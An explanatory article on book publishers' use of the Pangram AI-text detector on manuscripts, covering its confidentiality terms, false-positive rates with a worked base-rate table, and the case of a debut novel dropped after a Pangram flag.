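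The main difference between Pangram and ChatGPT is that Pangram promises never to train any AI system on submitted text, so an editor doesn't have to find a setting to prevent this. Pangram stores text much as ChatGPT does, and a novel can stay in an editor's Pangram history for years. Emi doesn't say whether Pangram's own staff can open it.

Pangram's *Data Privacy*, a set of answers written mainly for teachers, says the company never shares data with third parties. Emi was more exact, writing that Pangram uses cloud providers, which have to keep the text confidential, and that the company may have to hand over personal information if the law requires it. Emi also wrote that, as of August 2025, Pangram had never had a data breach.

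Emi tells users they may check text they don't own, such as somebody else's writing on a website. This means Pangram won't object, but it doesn't give an editor the author's permission to upload an unpublished novel.

After the newsletter platform Substack added Pangram in July 2026, Smiley wrote in *Why I won’t be using Pangram AI scoring* that the chance of Pangram not training on users' writing was "almost zero". Smiley offers no evidence for this, and Pangram has promised in writing not to train on it. Smiley also asks whose terms apply when text reaches Pangram through another company, which is a better question. A publisher that uses a detector built into other software would need to ask that too.

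Grammarly, the writing assistant, also offers a detector, but under different rules. *Product Improvement and Training Control*, from its parent company Superhuman, says the company may train its models on content from individual accounts unless the user opts out. An agent who checks a novel through such an account may therefore give away more than an editor who uses Pangram.

### How often Pangram is wrong

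A detector can wrongly flag human writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). The best-known independent test, a University of Chicago study from August 2025, compared Pangram with three other detectors on nearly 2,000 human-written passages, including extracts from novels, and on AI-written counterparts. Pangram's false-positive rate on medium and long passages was close to zero, as *Pangram Labs Review* also notes.

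People often quote a more precise figure, one false positive in 10,000. Hackceleration credits it to researchers at Chicago and the University of Maryland, while Smiley calls it Pangram's own claim. The Chicago sample was too small to establish it, because even a detector that made no mistakes on 2,000 human passages could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 1 in 670. According to Smiley, critics also object that the figure comes from laboratory tests on pre-pandemic writing, and that some groups, such as people writing in a second language, may face more false positives.

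Hackceleration also reports that Pangram tied for first place, with a score of 99.3 percent, in a competition at COLING 2025, a computational linguistics conference. The score is the share of AI text a detector caught when it was allowed to wrongly flag 5 percent of human texts. A publisher that accepted that error rate would wrongly accuse one in twenty authors who hadn't used AI.

According to Friedman, Pangram says it would rather miss some AI text than accuse a human. Friedman also wonders whether detectors can keep up with writers who use AI skilfully. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the book. A chapter is hard to classify if a novelist asked Claude to fix its pacing and then rewrote the result. Tests on separate passages are little help in judging how detectors handle such chapters, and nobody seems to have tested Pangram on a large set of unpublished novels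 whose origins were known.

A 2026 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University used Pangram to check books on sale. It found substantial AI assistance in 20 percent of the Amazon ebooks in its data, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The estimate assumes that Pangram's results are correct, so it can't be used to judge Pangram's accuracy.

The study also flagged *Daggermouth*, a bestselling romance that H.M. Wolfe self-published before Simon & Schuster picked it up. Wolfe denied using AI. The publisher stood by her and said nobody should draw conclusions about an author from tools that had produced false positives. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, replied that several outside studies had confirmed its accuracy. Both statements can be true, since an accurate detector still makes some mistakes.

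Some writers say detectors have wrongly flagged their work as AI. Kathleen Schmidt, who writes a newsletter about publishing, ran her own work through Pangram and got a score of 80 percent AI, according to Niumata in *The $2.5 Million Question*. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who has written nonfiction for more than 20 years, told NPR that a prospective client had turned her down because several detectors flagged her sample (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026). She didn't contest the decision because the job was minor, but she has changed her style.

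Outsiders can't check these accounts, because honest and dishonest writers would both deny using AI. Friedman thinks complaints about accuracy usually come from people who used a detector other than Pangram, used Pangram's free version, or tested too short a passage. That may explain many of the complaints, but it doesn't help a writer like McGraw, who had no say in which tools the client used.

### False positives across thousands of submissions

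Suppose publishers check 10,000 different novels in a year, and AI wrote much of 500 of them. The detector catches 95 percent of those, or 475. The number of honest authors it flags depends on its false-positive rate for whole books:

| False-positive rate | Human-written novels wrongly flagged, out of 9,500 | Share of all flagged novels that are human-written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 | 0.2% |
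| 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 17% |

At the usually quoted false positive rate, almost every flag would be correct, but one author a year would still be falsely accused. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, which the Chicago sample can't rule out, about ten authors a year would be falsely accused.

A flag is less reliable if few of the novels contain AI writing. Agents have already screened the books they send out, so the number with AI writing might be 100 in 10,000 instead of 500. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, almost one in ten flagged novels would then be human-written.

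The tests measured single passages, however, and a 100,000-word novel contains 250 passages of 400 words. If the detector wrongly flags one passage in 10,000 at random, about 2.5 percent of human-written novels, or roughly 235 of the 9,500, will have at least one flagged passage. An editor should therefore ignore a single flagged page. But the errors may not be random. If a writer's natural style resembles a chatbot's, the detector may flag many pages, and the report will look just like one for a machine-written book.

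Asking another publisher to run Pangram wouldn't help that writer, because the same version of the software should give much the same result for the same file. Matching reports from five publishers are therefore little more evidence than a report from one.

### *Wild Horse Country*

In November 2026 a publisher's check ended the sale of a first novel that was already doing well abroad. *Wild Horse Country*, by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, is a love story about an Englishwoman who inherits a share in her estranged father's mustang sanctuary in Nevada. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, had sent it to publishers in several countries.

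Most of what is known comes from a letter O'Keefe wrote to colleagues, which Jeff Sneider printed in his newsletter, The InSneider, and Schmidt reposted. O'Keefe wrote that she had learned of concerns about the book at nine that morning, and that a "renowned publisher in the UK" had checked it with Pangram Pro, which indicated that the text contained AI-generated writing. The publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, whose parent company, Penguin Random House, has said openly that it uses AI detection, according to Friedman.

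According to the letter, O'Keefe asked O'Connor Mertens about AI before taking her on, and the author said "categorically" that she had not used it. The agency's contract also bans AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe then ran parts of the novel through detectors from Grammarly and Winston, and both classified them as human-written. So O'Keefe had apparently sent some of the book to two outside companies before the publisher sent it to a third. The letter doesn't say what kind of accounts she used or whether the author had agreed.

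O'Connor Mertens showed O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She admitted using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but denied that a language model had written any of her prose. O'Keefe concluded that the Pangram result contradicted this. She consulted the agency's managing directors and then, "out of an abundance of caution", dropped the author, suspended every deal in progress and promised to undo those already agreed. According to the letter, all this happened on the day the publisher contacted her.

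The losses may be large. *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a post by Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software, lists a two-book pre-empt from the German publisher Ullstein and offers from the Netherlands and Italy. One of Sneider's sources said the American rights were about to sell for "a ton" of money. O'Connor Mertens has since denied the allegations in a statement to The Bookseller, and she is taking legal advice, according to Entangled Text.

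Schmidt asked why Pangram had flagged a book that two other detectors had not. Pangram may be more accurate, or it may be wrong. Both results could also be right, because O'Keefe checked only portions of the novel and the publisher may have checked all of it. The letter calls the result "very concerning" but gives no percentage and doesn't identify any passages, so outsiders can't tell how much of the book Pangram flagged.

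Many writers were outraged that a detector's score had outweighed eleven drafts. Friedman argues that drafts prove little, because a writer can use AI between drafts, and good notes make AI more useful. She cites the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien, whose Canadian publisher dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of a novel longlisted for the Prix Goncourt. Having drafts to show may have hurt him.

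Drafts could still be useful if somebody compared them with the detector's report. A flagged chapter that grew sentence by sentence over six drafts would be harder to blame on a chatbot than one that appeared complete overnight. That comparison takes days, and O'Keefe made her decision within hours. The agent could have paused the sale until the comparison was done, which would have protected buyers nearly as well as dropping the author.

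The case also shows a different risk to confidentiality. The damage came from Pangram's result, which passed from a publisher to an agent, then to other publishers and a newsletter. There is no sign that Pangram leaked any of the novel, but its promise to keep its checks confidential doesn't stop customers from telling people what they found.

### Why publishers check

Publishers have to answer for the books they sell, even if an author's promise turns out to be false. In July 2026 another agency, Europa Content, withdrew Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* shortly after a multimillion-dollar sale because it couldn't verify that Falade had written all of it. Falade denies the accusations and calls them racially motivated, according to To Vima. A publisher's doubts cost everybody much less money if they come up before the auction.

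In 2025, 70 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Jonathan Franzen, asked publishers to pledge never to release books created by machines. A publisher could hardly keep that pledge just by asking authors whether they had used AI. Careful reading helps, but editors disagree about what AI prose sounds like, and they too can make false accusations.

The best use of a detector is probably to decide which manuscripts need a closer look. Friedman suggests that an editor who gets a worrying result could tell the author that AI was clearly involved and ask how. That is kinder than a rejection, but the editor would be assuming the detector is right. It would be fairer to show the author the flagged passages and ask how she wrote them.

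Companies that sell detectors can benefit from AI scandals. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, reports that Pangram has been getting credit for helping to sink a lucrative book deal and for exposing AI use at two newspapers. In Unpublished's *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year*, a journalist describes first hearing about *Shy Girl* from a Pangram account executive, who sent him a link to the old Reddit thread. She shared public gossip rather than a customer's file, but a company with this incentive and access to confidential manuscripts should have a strict rule about what its sales staff discuss with reporters.

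### The objection to secret checks

Niumata objects to editors and journalists putting manuscripts into Pangram "without the author's knowledge or consent". An author who doesn't know about the check can't ask which version of the software the editor used or point out that the file contained someone else's edits. If the editor declines the book, the author may never learn there was a result to dispute.

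Fear of being checked affects honest writers too. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that the software is making authors alter their writing. A novelist who removes a good sentence because a detector might flag it makes the book worse.

In Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), Jennifer Weltz, president of the Jean V. Naggar Literary Agency, blamed the *Shy Girl* affair on a lack of "communication and transparency". Publishers could remove most of the secrecy around their own checks, at almost no cost, by adding a line to their submissions pages that names the detector and explains what happens when it flags a manuscript.

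Agents disagree on how to handle authors' use of AI. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, McKean (2026), an agent, answers "99.9% of the time, no", though the figure is a guess and McKean mentions one writer whose full manuscript an agent had rejected because of Pangram. McKean would just turn down a stranger's manuscript that felt machine-written, and would talk to a client directly instead of using software. To Vima reports that some agents vet manuscripts with detectors, some refuse any author who uses AI even for research, and some avoid asking.

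McKean's method keeps the book confidential, but it doesn't protect an author from false suspicion. If a human writer's prose strikes an agent as artificial, the writer gets the same rejection as someone who cheated, and has no detector report to challenge. But the agent tells nobody else, so the author can still submit to other agents.

Farber (2026), in *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, calls for collective action before the industry's "witch hunts" get worse. Farber is a literary scout, who finds promising manuscripts for publishers and producers, and scouts depend on trust between agents and editors. A common approach would be most useful in the hours after a detector flags a manuscript. Agents and publishers could agree that the author sees the full report first, that a person reads the flagged passages, and that nobody tells other buyers until the author has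 had a week to reply. O'Connor Mertens might still have lost her deals under such a rule, but the decision would have been based on more than a morning's work.

### Whether the Authors Guild's clause covers detectors

The Guild's upload clause, which restricts consumer-facing AI, could cover Pangram. The software is an AI system, and anyone can paste text into it on Pangram's website. The clause also gives assessment as an example of a forbidden purpose, and deciding whether a machine wrote a book is arguably assessment. A publisher would answer that it uses a business account and that the Guild was worried about chatbots and training. That argument would probably succeed for a business account but not for the free website.

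Before a sale, when the clause doesn't yet apply, an author can put a notice on the manuscript. McKean offers sample wording that refuses permission for use with AI detection software or large language models. McKean thinks the notice won't make an author look paranoid, but admits that it can't guarantee compliance.

An author could also set separate rules for the two uses. A publisher uses a detector to judge whether it can safely buy the book, while an editor may use a chatbot's summary instead of reading it. The notice might say, "You may check this manuscript with a detector that doesn't train on it, if you send us the full report before sharing the result. Please don't put it into a chatbot." It should name the kind of tool as well as the purpose, because an editor can also ask ChatGPT whether AI wrote a novel, which would send the book to OpenAI and produce an unreliable answer.

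When Substack introduced Pangram, writers had to scan an article before they could block its scoring, which Smiley called a "catch-22". Within about two days, Substack let them turn detection off without a scan. Publishers could offer a similar choice on submission forms, with separate boxes for detection and AI summaries.

A first-time novelist may not feel free to tick "no" to detection, for fear that the editor will assume AI wrote the book, and some editors would. If the agent ran the check and sent the report, the publisher wouldn't have to upload the manuscript, but it would have to trust that the agent had checked the same file. A detector on the publisher's own computers would solve the confidentiality problem. But the one freely available detector in the Chicago study did much worse than the commercial ones, so for now a publisher that ran its own detector would probably have to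 accept more false accusations.
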